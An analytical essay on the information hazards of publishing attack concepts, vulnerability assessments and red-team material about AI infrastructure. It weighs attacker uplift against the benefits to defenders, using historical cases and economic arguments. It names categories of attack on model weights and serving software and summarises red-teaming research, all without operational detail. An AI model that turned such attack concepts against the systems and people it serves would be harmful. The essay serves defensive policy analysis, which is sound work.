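# Information Hazards of Publishing Attack Concepts and Red-Team Material on AI Infrastructure

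## What AI infrastructure is and what an information hazard is

AI infrastructure is everything needed to train and run AI systems, including data centres with their power and cooling, chips, networks, software, and stored model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. Researchers, think tanks and companies publish descriptions of how someone could attack AI infrastructure, usually in the hope of getting it better defended, and strategists publish accounts of how states might sabotage each other's AI projects. Critics say this work gives attackers ideas, priorities and sometimes methods they would otherwise have lacked. Supporters say that capable attackers already know most of it, and that people won't pay to fix weaknesses they haven't heard of.

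### The layers and who defends them

*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), divides AI infrastructure into four parts: models and their software, computing facilities, chip design and manufacture, and the systems that deliver models to customers. It treats power, water and communications as separate sectors unless they are built specifically for AI computation or become an inherent part of it. AI infrastructure therefore includes a generating plant on a data centre's own campus, but presumably not a town waterworks that also supplies a data centre. A division into five layers is more convenient for working out who would have to stop an attack.

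The lowest layer is the buildings, with their power and cooling. Private companies own and guard most of them but don't control the utilities they depend on. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes the water systems behind the big American data centre clusters as mostly municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with very small IT staffs. State commissions regulate local power distribution. Federal physical-security rules for cloud services cover the systems that host federal work but not most commercial ones. No federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to data centres and leading the response to attacks on them.

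The chips and their supply form the layer above the buildings. A few firms design the specialised processors, and the data centre operator has to take much of their security on trust. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), notes that buyers have little leverage to demand more security because there are so few vendors. Outsiders can't easily check the chips' security either, because the designs are proprietary.

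The third layer is the networks and the serving software, which carries a user's request to a model and returns the answer. Contracts and custom divide the duty to defend this layer. In the usual arrangement for cloud computing, as Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) summarises it, the cloud provider secures the hardware and the layers that divide it among customers. Customers secure their own data, accounts, settings and applications, and responsibility for some areas remains unclear. AI adds another party, the model's developer. *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, makes the developer responsible for the model, its interfaces and its data centres. If the developer rents those data centres, the usual cloud arrangement also applies between the developer and the cloud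 provider.

The model's weights belong to the developer. Stolen weights are easy to use, and the thief avoids an investment that *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that draws on 21 experts, puts at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and IAPS considers them unusually defensible for that reason. Checkpoints, which engineers save during a long training run so that they can restart after a failure, complicate this defence. Each one is a portable copy of the model, and FAI finds that existing security standards don't sufficiently cover the systems that hold them. The know-how behind a model is even harder to contain. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues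 (2026) point out that this know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so no single safeguard protects it.

The top layer is the deployed model, which users and other programs interact with directly. The developer and whoever has built a product on the model defend it. Many of its flaws have no fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers have studied one well-known class of error in image-recognition models for more than a decade with little progress, whereas a small code change often removes an ordinary software bug. A developer that has released a model's weights for anyone to download can't recall the copies to fix them.

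So responsibility for defence is divided among several parties. IAPS lists weaknesses whose defence is shared by several vendors and providers among the most urgent to fix. It also expects firms to underinvest in security, because some of the harm from a breach falls on national security and on competitors. An author who finds one of these shared weaknesses may have no single party to warn, which complicates coordinated disclosure (telling those who can fix a weakness first, and the public after an agreed delay).

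One proposed remedy is to give AI the legal status of critical infrastructure. The United States recognises 16 such sectors, and AI is not among them. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that ARI wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to lead a new AI sector, and that Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicts a dispute over who would lead it. Industry groups were still pressing for the designation in late November 2026. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) cites sources who say the designation would mainly serve to increase surveillance of AI's critics.

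### From framework to exploit

Publications about attacks on these layers differ greatly in how much work they leave for an attacker. The table lists the kinds of publication in order, starting with the kind that leaves the most work.

| Kind of publication | What it contains | A harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic framework | Reasons for hostile acts, or an order among them, without a method | A ladder of state responses that runs from diplomatic protest through sanctions to sabotage |
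| Attack concept | An account of how an attack could work, without the full means of doing it | The remark that an intruder could copy a model's weights and run the model elsewhere |
| Vulnerability assessment | A survey of where defences fall short | FAI's comparison of general security standards with the needs of AI training centres |
| Red-team playbook | A written method for testing a system by acting as its attacker | A bank's plan for testing its own customer chatbot, with agreed hours and a rule for when to stop |
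| Exploit | Working code or a working procedure that uses a weakness | A program that crashes a deliberately broken practice server in a security course |

The strategic frameworks most relevant here are escalation frameworks, which list the hostile steps that states might take against each other, in order from mild to severe. They can cover sabotage with little or no technical content.

Vulnerability assessments vary the most of the five. FAI's paper names no site and tries to stay neutral between hardware makers. Its main finding is that the common standards were not written with AI training in mind, so operators either treat a training centre like any other data centre or improvise. RAND's work is more specific. Its 2024 study of weight theft identified 38 distinct routes of attack and estimated how feasible each would be for different categories of attacker, according to *Securing AI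 Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which know-how could leak, and match five levels of security to five levels of adversary. Both studies usefully sort the possibilities, though neither is close to a set of instructions.

Red-team playbooks come from ordinary computer security. A red team simulates an adversary's attack so that defenders can find out what works, under rules of engagement that the system's owner has agreed to. In a full exercise, the team plans, scans the system, analyses its weaknesses and then exploits them. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers recorded a team attacking an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the planning, scanning or analysis stages. If that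 review is representative, published AI red-team material mostly concerns the top layer, the deployed model, and much less the buildings and networks underneath.

The table is ordered by completeness, not danger. An exploit is nearly useless once every operator has installed a patch (a software change that removes the flaw), but an attack concept may be very useful to a reader with a laboratory and a budget.

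### Bostrom's typology

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition includes potential spread, so an unpublished draft on a think tank's server can qualify. It excludes false information, such as a rumour about a weakness that doesn't exist, even if that information causes harm.

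The definition also leaves out benefits, so calling a paper an information hazard means that it carries a risk but does not settle whether it should be published. Bostrom says he is cataloguing ways in which knowledge can do harm, without trying to determine how common or serious they are. He adds that in many cases "the best response is no response", since people may invest too little in gathering and sharing information even after accounting for the hazards.

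He sorts hazards in two ways, by the harm they lead to and by the form in which the information travels. The second is the useful one here, and five of its six types come up repeatedly. (The sixth, the evocation hazard, concerns vivid presentation that stirs up undesirable states of mind.)

A data hazard is a risk that comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The detailed security plan of a working data centre would pose this kind of risk to AI infrastructure.

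An idea hazard does not require such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Similarly, the mere suggestion that a state could spoil a rival's training run without destroying anything might be enough to prompt capable engineers to start developing a method.

An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to information that is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and that anyone who singles out the most potent ones shortens the search. A report that identified the two most damaging of fifty publicly documented data-centre weaknesses would create this hazard even if it contained no new facts. This type of hazard probably fits the literature on AI infrastructure best, because much of that literature cites open sources. It is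 also the most awkward type for defenders, because the better they identify their worst weaknesses, the more an adversary could gain from reading their findings.

A template hazard arises when people have an example to imitate. Bostrom includes both bad role models and the processes and structures that one firm copies from another. A red-team playbook that shows how to divide an attack among specialists could serve as a template even for a group that ignored all its technical content.

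The last of the five is the signalling hazard, in which a communication reveals something harmful about its sender. If an AI company publishes at length on the theft of weights and never mentions sabotage, readers may infer that it has prepared for theft but not for sabotage. In Bostrom's own example, serious scholars may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they fear being taken for cranks, and society then loses the research.

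Staying silent can also be risky. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

### Attackers and uplift

How much any of this helps an attacker depends on who is reading. Most attackers are states, criminals, violent extremists or lone individuals. These classes group attackers by motive and organisation, while RAND's scale ranks them by capacity, from opportunistic criminals after money up to the best-funded state operations. The two don't match exactly, because a strong criminal group may well be more capable than a weak state.

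States have the clearest record of attacking AI infrastructure. On 1 March 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps used drones to strike three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which the American Security Project calls the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centres. Criminals could make money by stealing model weights or halting a service. On violent extremists, the American Security Project reports attacks with homemade explosives on equipment outside data centres, and warnings from intelligence agencies that worse may follow. It attributes the attacks to "protesters and anti-AI groups", a phrase that fails to distinguish violent extremists from other critics of AI. Based on the 2026 midterm results, Boguslaw counts a majority of Americans as critics of AI models, and hardly any of them are violent extremists. IAPS describes a significant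 breach at OpenAI in 2023 that the company judged to be the work of a lone individual with no link to a foreign government. OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities.

Attackers in any of the four classes might have insider access, buy it or coerce someone into providing it, so insiders aren't a separate class. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches are five times as frequent as breaches from outside. Such figures deserve some caution, because American data centres have no general duty to report physical intrusions and operators rarely do.

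Uplift is the amount by which a publication increases an attacker's chance of success or the expected harm. Let p₁ be the chance that a given attacker carries out a successful attack with the publication available, and p₀ the chance without it, all else being equal. The uplift in the chance of success is p₁ − p₀. If the publication also changes the harm from a successful attack, from h₀ to h₁, the uplift in expected harm is p₁h₁ − p₀h₀. Both calculations hold defences fixed so that any benefit to defenders from the same publication can be counted separately.

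Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 60 percent chance of stealing a model's weights whether or not a report appears. The state is a very dangerous attacker, but its uplift from the report is zero. It has counterfactual possession, meaning that it would have had the knowledge without the report. A small group whose chance rises from 1 percent to 3 percent gets an uplift of two percentage points, although it will still almost certainly fail. A publication can also prompt an attempt that nobody would otherwise have made, in which case p₀ is zero and all of p₁ is uplift.

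Nobody ever observes p₀. If an attacker's computer contains a think tank's report, investigators can infer that the attacker probably read it, but not whether the attack would have gone ahead without it.

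## How a published attack idea can help an attacker

Nobody observes p₀, but we can split the route from reading a text to attacking into steps and ask what the text adds at each. The reader has to notice the idea, judge it feasible, choose a target, fill in any missing knowledge, and act. If q₁ to q₅ are the chances of completing each step given success at the earlier ones, the chance of a successful attack is their product, q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅.

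Because the chances of the steps multiply, how much a text helps an attacker depends heavily on steps it doesn't affect. Suppose a small group's chances at the five steps are 10, 50, 80, 5 and 50 percent. Its overall chance is 0.1 percent, and a report that ensures the group notices the idea raises that to 1 percent. For a better-equipped group that differs only in having an 80 percent chance of filling in the missing knowledge, instead of 5 percent, the same report raises the overall chance from 1.6 to 16 percent. Both groups learn the same thing, but the second group's chance rises by sixteen times as many percentage points.

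### From reading to acting

Al-Qaeda's attempt to make biological weapons is unusually well documented because a journalist in Kabul bought two computers that reportedly came from the office of its military chief, Muhammad Atif. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center, quotes a message to Atif, dated 15 April 1999, in which Osama bin Laden's deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri described a book on chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that, although these weapons were extremely dangerous, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" with repeated warnings about how easy they were to make.

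Those warnings covered the first two steps, because Al-Qaeda learned from them both that the option existed and that people who ought to know considered it feasible. Such reassurance can be more useful to an attacker than technical detail. Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, gives the example of a biography of Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, which described his bomb closely. McVeigh's design was known to have worked, whereas a would-be bomber can't tell which of the many designs on the internet work and may not dare to test one.

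Boyd objects to news coverage that could help an attacker choose a target. News outlets picked one State Department cable out of the huge WikiLeaks release, and the cable listed sites around the world whose destruction would seriously harm American security. An attacker could in principle have found it among the thousands of others or drawn up a similar list, but the coverage made this unnecessary.

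Al-Qaeda ran into trouble at the fourth step, filling in the missing knowledge. The book referred al-Zawahiri to journal articles and further books, and he asked Atif to find someone who could get them. He also thought that looking for a specialist would be faster, safer and cheaper than relying on their own research. The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. It had enough literature, but the microbiologist whom al-Qaeda recruited couldn't obtain the materials he needed and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory when American-led forces intervened in Afghanistan in October 2001.

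Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, places the failure at a later stage and attributes the absence of a successful WMD attack on the United States to counterterrorism pressure rather than a lack of ambition or technical ability. The record of failed recruitment and missing materials suggests that ability was also a problem. On either account, al-Qaeda's effort failed well after the reading stage.

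That is probably typical of attacks that need materials, a workshop and practical skill. A software exploit, however, supplies the knowledge an attacker lacks, so someone who downloads one can act almost as soon as they learn of the attack. A published idea should therefore usually be less useful against a data centre's buildings than against its serving software, unless the reader is a state that already has the means for a physical attack.

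### The Goldilocks zone

The same chain looks different for each reader. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) is the best-known attempt to identify which readers matter. It followed a dispute over OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear of misuse, but its framework covers knowledge in general and works just as well for knowledge about attacking AI systems. The two main factors on the attacker's side are whether the attacker would have obtained the knowledge without the publication (counterfactual possession) and how well the attacker can absorb and apply it.

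Without the publication, an attacker could still get the knowledge by discovering it independently, learning it from another attacker, or reading it in someone else's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the last possibility when deciding whether to publish, because if they all assume a rival will publish soon anyway, everyone publishes. They suggest researchers instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

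This is a rule for making decisions, and it differs from how uplift is measured. An attacker's chance of success without a given paper, p₀, includes whatever he could learn from other papers. Anyone estimating how much harm a paper did therefore has to account for those other papers, even if its author was right to ignore them before publishing. An obvious objection to the rule is that a lone author doesn't control the field. If others really will publish, an author who stays silent gives up the benefits of the work and prevents very little harm. The rule makes most sense where a field is small enough for its members to influence each other, which may be true of research on the security of AI data centres.

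Attackers must read a publication before they can absorb and apply what it contains, and some do read this kind of material. Boyd cites a captured al-Qaeda manual that recommends newspapers, books and official publications. The manual also says public sources can provide at least 80 percent of the information about an enemy. In a 2010 document describing its attempt to blow up two cargo aircraft, an al-Qaeda affiliate referred to a cargo inspection assessment by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. The reference shows that the group knew of the assessment, but not that the assessment made the attempt easier.

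Sufficiency is the share of what an attacker needs that the publication contains. It ranges from a text that provides everything to one that leaves the attacker to spend heavily on equipment and missing knowledge. Transferability is how easily one side can use knowledge written for the other. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example that knowing the design of a detection system can help an attacker avoid detection. Similarly, a company's detailed account of how it watches for theft of its model weights would be meant for defense but highly transferable.

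They use these factors to derive what they call the Goldilocks zone, the middle range of attacker capability where a publication has the most effect. Attackers in this zone can apply the knowledge but would not have found it themselves. The effect is close to zero for less capable people, who couldn't use the knowledge, and small for people about as capable as the researchers, who would probably discover it unaided.

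The hump's position depends on what the author releases. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an "Einstein case", in which only a handful of people in the world could have had the original insight. Almost no reader would then have discovered the idea independently, so the zone extends right to include even the strongest readers. They contrast this with the "script kiddie" case, named after amateurs who run other people's hacking tools. Releasing code that takes almost no skill to run extends the zone left to include readers with little skill.

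A single release often combines several of these. The idea alone is most useful to very capable actors who had come close to it but missed it. A full paper also helps competent engineers who could build a working method from a good description but would never have thought of the idea. Once the paper is out, ready-made code mostly helps people who couldn't write it themselves, and adds little for the first two groups, who could. Trained model weights mainly help people who can't afford to train a model.

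Holding back the code therefore protects mostly against weak attackers. It does much less against a foreign intelligence service, which may have found an idea described in the introduction more valuable than the code. The protection can also weaken over time. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a paper published without tools often prompts further work that lowers the barriers to attack, and AI models that can write the code from a description would speed this up.

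They also warn against judging a release only by the most capable attackers. Authors often claim that a great power already knows all this, which may be true but leaves out everyone in the middle of the graph. The graph is a sketch, with no measurements of how wide that middle zone is or how many actors fall inside it.

### Would attackers think of it anyway?

Boyd doubts the common defence of publishing attack ideas, which is that attackers will think of them without help. One reason is that thousands of educated people proposing scenarios in public will cover more ground than a small group of plotters can, even a clever one. Boyd collects several versions of the defence. A journalist at *Slate* magazine, who had described a gap in airport screening in 2005, wrote that "any terrorist worth his AK-47 realized it a long time ago". Marvin Cetron, a futurist who has published lists of possible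 plots, said that he no longer worried about giving terrorists ideas.

Al-Zawahiri's message is the best piece of evidence for Boyd's view. It was private, and al-Zawahiri had no obvious reason to exaggerate his enemies' influence to a colleague. If the leaders of the most ambitious terrorist organisation of the time needed their enemies to point out a whole class of weapons, it can't be generally true that attackers think of everything.

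But the message does not prove where al-Qaeda's interest came from. Pita and Gunaratna report that George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced it to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. It may instead have come from a television appearance in November 1997, when William Cohen, the US defence secretary, held up a bag of sugar and said what the same amount of anthrax could do to Washington. According to Harmouch, al-Qaeda was also trying to acquire nuclear material in the 1990s, so it wanted to kill on a large scale before the message was written. At most, the message is evidence that al-Qaeda, already wanting to do this, learned from public warnings which weapons to look into.

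Al-Zawahiri described those warnings as repeated statements by officials that something terrible was easy to do. If ideas usually reach attackers this way, the risky part of a report on AI infrastructure may be the sentence in its press release that calls an attack cheap and hard to stop, which a careful review of the technical appendix would miss.

Boyd also describes a case involving a state. In 1975 the *Sunday Times* revealed that the British patent office had allowed publication of the formula for a nerve agent. Several countries had declassified the formula years earlier. A patent agent said at the time that an amateur could not have found the document without the newspaper's help. The weapons analyst Geoffrey Forden believes the story set off Iraq's nerve gas programme, but Boyd gives Forden's view in a single sentence, so it is weak evidence. If Forden is right, a newspaper story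 about a public document prompted a government that already had chemists and money to start a nerve gas programme.

Boyd uses such cases to argue for voluntary restraint. He wants scientists, journalists and other citizens to hold back, and the public to disapprove of those who don't. He does not want censorship, which he thinks would be unlawful, ineffective or both, and which can backfire in the way Bostrom describes. He thinks someone who has found a weakness should ask whether anyone can fix it in time, and whether they can alert the government without alerting everybody else. He approves of how ABC News handled its 2005 investigation of security at research reactors on 25 American campuses. Six weeks before the broadcast, it told the universities and the government what it had found. Boyd also admits in a note that he once co-wrote a paper proposing several new terrorist plots.

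He raises a difficulty for his own argument. In the decade after the 11 September 2001 attacks, people publicly identified weaknesses in many targets, and terrorists did not exploit them. In October 2002, two snipers using a converted car killed ten people around Washington. Commentators called the attack an ideal template, but eight years later nobody had copied it. The plots that did take place, such as Najibullah Zazi's 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway, required no special coordination or insight into security gaps.

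Boyd answers that one spectacular attack could overturn this record, so people should assess the danger in advance and not from recent experience. That is fair for rare catastrophes, which leave little data, but less convincing for ordinary attacks. If terrorists routinely searched the press for weaknesses, so many publications should have led to at least a few matching attacks. Boyd was looking for examples, yet cites no terrorist attack that succeeded because of a publication.

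This record does not show that attackers think of everything, though. A simpler explanation is that most terrorists neither had clever ideas nor needed them, because crude methods were available and they could not carry out the later steps of an elaborate attack. The typical publication has been fairly harmless so far for this reason, which would not hold for a more capable reader.

Boyd's examples of publications that did help mostly involve such readers. In August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, an unclassified history of the atomic bomb project. According to the historian Michael Gordin, Soviet research institutes received 30,000 copies in translation, and without the report the Soviets would have had to write their own guidebook. The Soviet Union would presumably have built a bomb anyway, so it would have had nearly all the information eventually, but later and with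 more work. Asking only whether attackers would have known anyway misses this kind of uplift. It is likely to matter for AI infrastructure, where states have been prominent among the attackers and a few months' delay in copying a rival's model could make a large difference.

### Adding up public information

Another common defence is that everything in a report was already public, as the president of the US National Academy of Sciences said about a study of the milk supply in 2005. Boyd calls this defence spurious because someone can assemble harmless facts into something quite sensitive. His two main examples of this aggregation are less clear than their reputation suggests.

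In 1964 Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the question of which country would be next to get the bomb. The laboratory assigned two physicists with new doctorates to design a credible atomic bomb from unclassified literature. They could use the laboratory's computers for unclassified work. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give hints through facial expressions. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original pair later left. By 1967 the physicists had a design that they considered credible without a test. The National Security Archive (2025) puts the work at three person-years.

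Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the design would have worked. Censors removed from the report nearly everything that could settle the question. In the surviving fragments, two reviewers from the laboratory say that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The only favourable verdict Wellerstein could find was a senior colleague's remark, which one of the physicists recalled decades later. The newer documents weaken this objection somewhat. A State Department notice from the time describes the design as workable, and James Frank, the laboratory's editor of the report, told officials that the experiment had succeeded. The technical grounds for that judgement are still secret.

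Even if the design was good, the physicists were unusual readers. Frank said that they ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers had not been sure of. Building a bomb would also have required plutonium, and the report estimated that a plant to produce it would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff. The experiment is decent evidence that the right readers can complete the knowledge step on paper using open literature, but it doesn't show that the literature can take anyone beyond that step.

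Boyd's other example is closer to AI infrastructure. Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, mapped the fibre-optic lines that connect American business and industry, and calculated which links mattered most. Gorman used only public material from the internet, Blumenfeld (2003) reported in *The Washington Post*. Executives of large financial firms who saw a demonstration suggested that he and his research partner should not leave the building with their laptop. Richard Clarke, who had recently been the White House's chief adviser on cyberterrorism, said that Gorman should get his grade and then burn the dissertation. In CNN's *A Virginia Students Dissertation Exposes U.S. Infrastruction Weak Spots* (2003), a spokesman for the Department of Homeland Security said the danger arose "when all of the information is put together into one report".

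Gorman's work would have saved an attacker months of searching, and it also produced new knowledge. He could click on a single cable running into an office building and see the names of 25 telecommunications providers, which no single provider's documents would have shown. The executives themselves were amazed at how far their systems depended on each other, so the information was evidently new even to the people with the most reason to know it. Whether each piece of information is public is therefore a poor guide to whether an attacker would have had the combined information without the publication. A better guide is whether anyone else has combined the pieces, and how much skill and patience that took.

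The university decided that Gorman would publish only the most general parts of his work. According to Rappaport's university magazine profile, *On the Map*, Gorman proposed keeping the more sensitive material in a separate report, and Homeland Security later became a main client of the mapping company he founded. Gorman told CNN he thought nobody could repeat his work because some of his sources had gone offline for security reasons.

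Durairajan, Barford and colleagues later built a similar map, described in *InterTubes* (2015), of the American long-distance fibre network from providers' own maps and public records. They shared the data with other researchers through a Homeland Security portal, twelve years after the department had asked Gorman not to publish his. Their map doesn't show the connections of individual buildings, so it doesn't prove that Gorman's most sensitive findings would have come out anyway. David Wetherall of Google and the University of Washington also doubted that the map measured risk well, complaining that it left out wireless and satellite links (Route Fifty, *Internet map shines a light on capacity and security*, 2015). An attacker who relied on such a map could be misled by the same omissions.

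### Steering attackers towards weak points

A publication can also change which targets attackers choose, even if they learn no new method from it. An attacker who has several possible targets and learns which are well defended can attack one of the others. The best evidence for this comes from car theft.

A thief who sees a steering-wheel lock can move on to the next car. LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden somewhere in the car, and the police can switch it on remotely after a theft. In the United States, nothing on the outside showed that a car had one. Ayres and Levitt's *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1997) found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where LoJack was present, and more modestly in the rest of the state. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), every three transmitters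 in a central city prevented about one theft a year. More than 90 percent of the benefit went to people other than the buyer, because thieves had to treat any car as possibly protected.

In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars were likely to have the same device. Ford had an exclusive agreement to install it in certain models in four states, and its dealers advertised this heavily. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts to measure the effect. The risk of theft for protected cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by about 22 a year, so roughly a fifth of the prevented thefts shifted to other owners. The study found no clear shift to other models, probably because many thieves were stealing to order for the trade in parts.

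Boyd applies the contrast to nuclear smuggling. He takes from Micah Lowenthal, who testified to the Senate in 2010, the idea that visible radiation monitors at ports may only send smugglers to other entry points, whereas uncertainty about the defences might deter them altogether. He concludes that publishing details of the detection system "guarantees" that it will have little effect on the overall risk. The Mexican figures don't support this. Thieves there knew which cars had the device, yet about four-fifths of the reduction in thefts was real. How readily attackers switch targets depends on how good the substitutes are. A state that wants the weights of one particular model has far fewer substitutes than a group that wants publicity from damaging any data centre.

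Hidden protection also worked partly because police caught thieves. The arrest rate for stolen cars with LoJack was three times the rate for cars without it. A foreign intelligence service working from its own territory has little reason to fear arrest, so uncertainty alone would probably deter it less than it deterred car thieves in Boston.

With those limits, the car studies suggest which details in a report on AI infrastructure are likely to redirect attacks. A public ranking of data centre operators by security would resemble Ford's advertising, and the lowest-ranked operators could expect some of the attackers deterred by the others. A statement that many operators run a certain hidden check, without naming them, would be closer to LoJack in the United States, provided that enough of them really run it.

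## How publication can help defenders

A public ranking of data centre operators by security could also help defenders. It would give customers of the lowest-ranked operators a reason to leave, which might push those operators to fix their weaknesses. Publication can improve defence in three other ways. It can warn owners who didn't know they had a problem, bring in more people to look for a fix, and let outsiders check that a fix works.

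### Warning owners, finding fixes and checking them

A warning is most useful when many owners share a weakness without knowing it. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes such a weakness in the software that runs AI models for users. By late 2025 the company's researchers had found critical flaws in several widely used programs of this kind, including ones from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. They traced all the flaws to one mistake, which had spread as developers copied code between projects, sometimes line for line. Meta had patched the original in October 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks*, but its patch didn't fix the copies. Researchers can privately notify every project they have checked, but they have to publish to reach the owners of copies they haven't found.

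Publication can help by bringing in people who may find weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should share information that terrorists could use. They distinguish general information, meaning data or analysis from which someone could discover new weaknesses, from target-specific information, which reveals a known weakness of a particular target or type of target. One of their examples of the first kind is performance data on fingerprint readers, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had put on its website. Two researchers, Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja, used the data to study the fingerprint checks at American borders. They found that a known terrorist could evade the checks, and they found a remedy that helped even against someone who knew exactly how the system worked. The government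 was adopting a version of the remedy when Shapiro and Siegel wrote.

The managers of the border system had never considered the problem, so they wouldn't have known which outside experts to consult. This is a good reason to release general information openly instead of showing it to a few selected people. It is a weaker reason to release information about a specific target, because anyone who has it already knows which owner to tell.

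Outsiders can also find problems with a fix after the owner has released it. In September 2024 Nvidia patched a severe flaw in a toolkit that lets isolated programs use its chips. The flaw could have let an attacker escape the isolation and reach the underlying machine. The next month the security company Trend Micro studied the patch and found it incomplete, as The Hacker News (2025) reported the following April. Customers who had installed the first update were less safe than they believed. If Nvidia had fixed the flaw without telling anyone, Trend Micro would probably have had no reason to examine the patch.

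### Why owners spend too little

All of this assumes that an owner who learns of a weakness wants to fix it, but often the owner doesn't, for a sound commercial reason. Shapiro and Siegel imagine terrorists attacking a chemical plant and releasing toxic gas. The owner would expect to pay for repairs to the plant, but probably not for the full cost of long-term medical care, disability benefits, the clean-up and lost business in the surrounding area. A firm that maximises its profits ignores these costs to outsiders, which economists call externalities, and so spends less on protection than would be best for society.

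A data centre operator is in much the same position. If an attack stops the service, the operator loses revenue. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, puts Amazon's loss from a five-hour outage in 2021 at $34 million. But customers bear most of their own losses, and a big data centre has many customers. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, a lawyer who advises companies on security incidents says an attack on a data centre could do more widespread damage than past attacks on suppliers have. If model weights are stolen, the operator may bear an even smaller share of the harm. The weights often belong to a tenant, and much of the remaining harm falls on competitors and national security, as IAPS points out. The operator might lose little except its reputation. So the gap between private and social cost is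 probably narrowest for outages and widest for theft.

In a hypothetical example, a protective measure costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a major theft over a building's life from 2 percent to 1 percent. The theft would cost the operator $400 million and everyone else $2.6 billion. The operator turns the measure down because it saves the operator only $4 million in expected losses, although it saves society as a whole $30 million. More generally, if a measure reduces the chance of an attack by d, and the attack would cost the operator L and everyone else E, the operator will pay up to dL for a measure worth d(L + E) to society. The operator won't buy a measure priced between those two amounts.

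Publication can shift some of E onto the operator. In the example, the operator would buy the measure once a theft cost it $1 billion instead of $400 million. That might happen if customers, insurers and courts could all see that the operator had ignored a published warning.

Shapiro and Siegel say the underspending gets worse when the industry knows too little about the threats, when the public knows too little to make the industry pay for the risks it creates, and when regulators cannot publish their assessments. Sharing information eases all three problems. Shapiro and Siegel credit it with helping to persuade power companies to stock spare transformers and nuclear plant operators to accept stricter security.

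Shapiro and Siegel are less impressed by regulation without publicity. When the American nuclear regulator revised its description of the attackers that power plants must be able to defeat, it left out some weapons listed as threats in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought defending against them would cost too much. Confidential reporting has a different drawback. Shapiro and Siegel cite a Congressional Research Service analysis, which found that protection from liability makes firms more willing to reveal weaknesses to the government but less likely to fix them.

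There is some evidence that outside pressure affects data centres' security budgets. The Security Industry Association (2025) reports that security gets about 5 percent of the cost of building a data centre and is often cut first when money is short. It adds that data centres make such cuts less often than other industries do, because they risk failing audits. The association represents companies that sell security equipment, so it has an interest in larger budgets, but saying that data centres make fewer cuts doesn't obviously serve that interest.

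Customers and insurers can't put much pressure on operators if they can't compare them. This is why IAPS wants a security standard for AI data centres, which would let companies prove their security to investors, insurers and customers. Lee expects that once rules separate compliant centres from the rest, investors and customers will move to the secure ones. A CyberScoop opinion piece predicts similar pressure on operators who can't show where their hardware came from.

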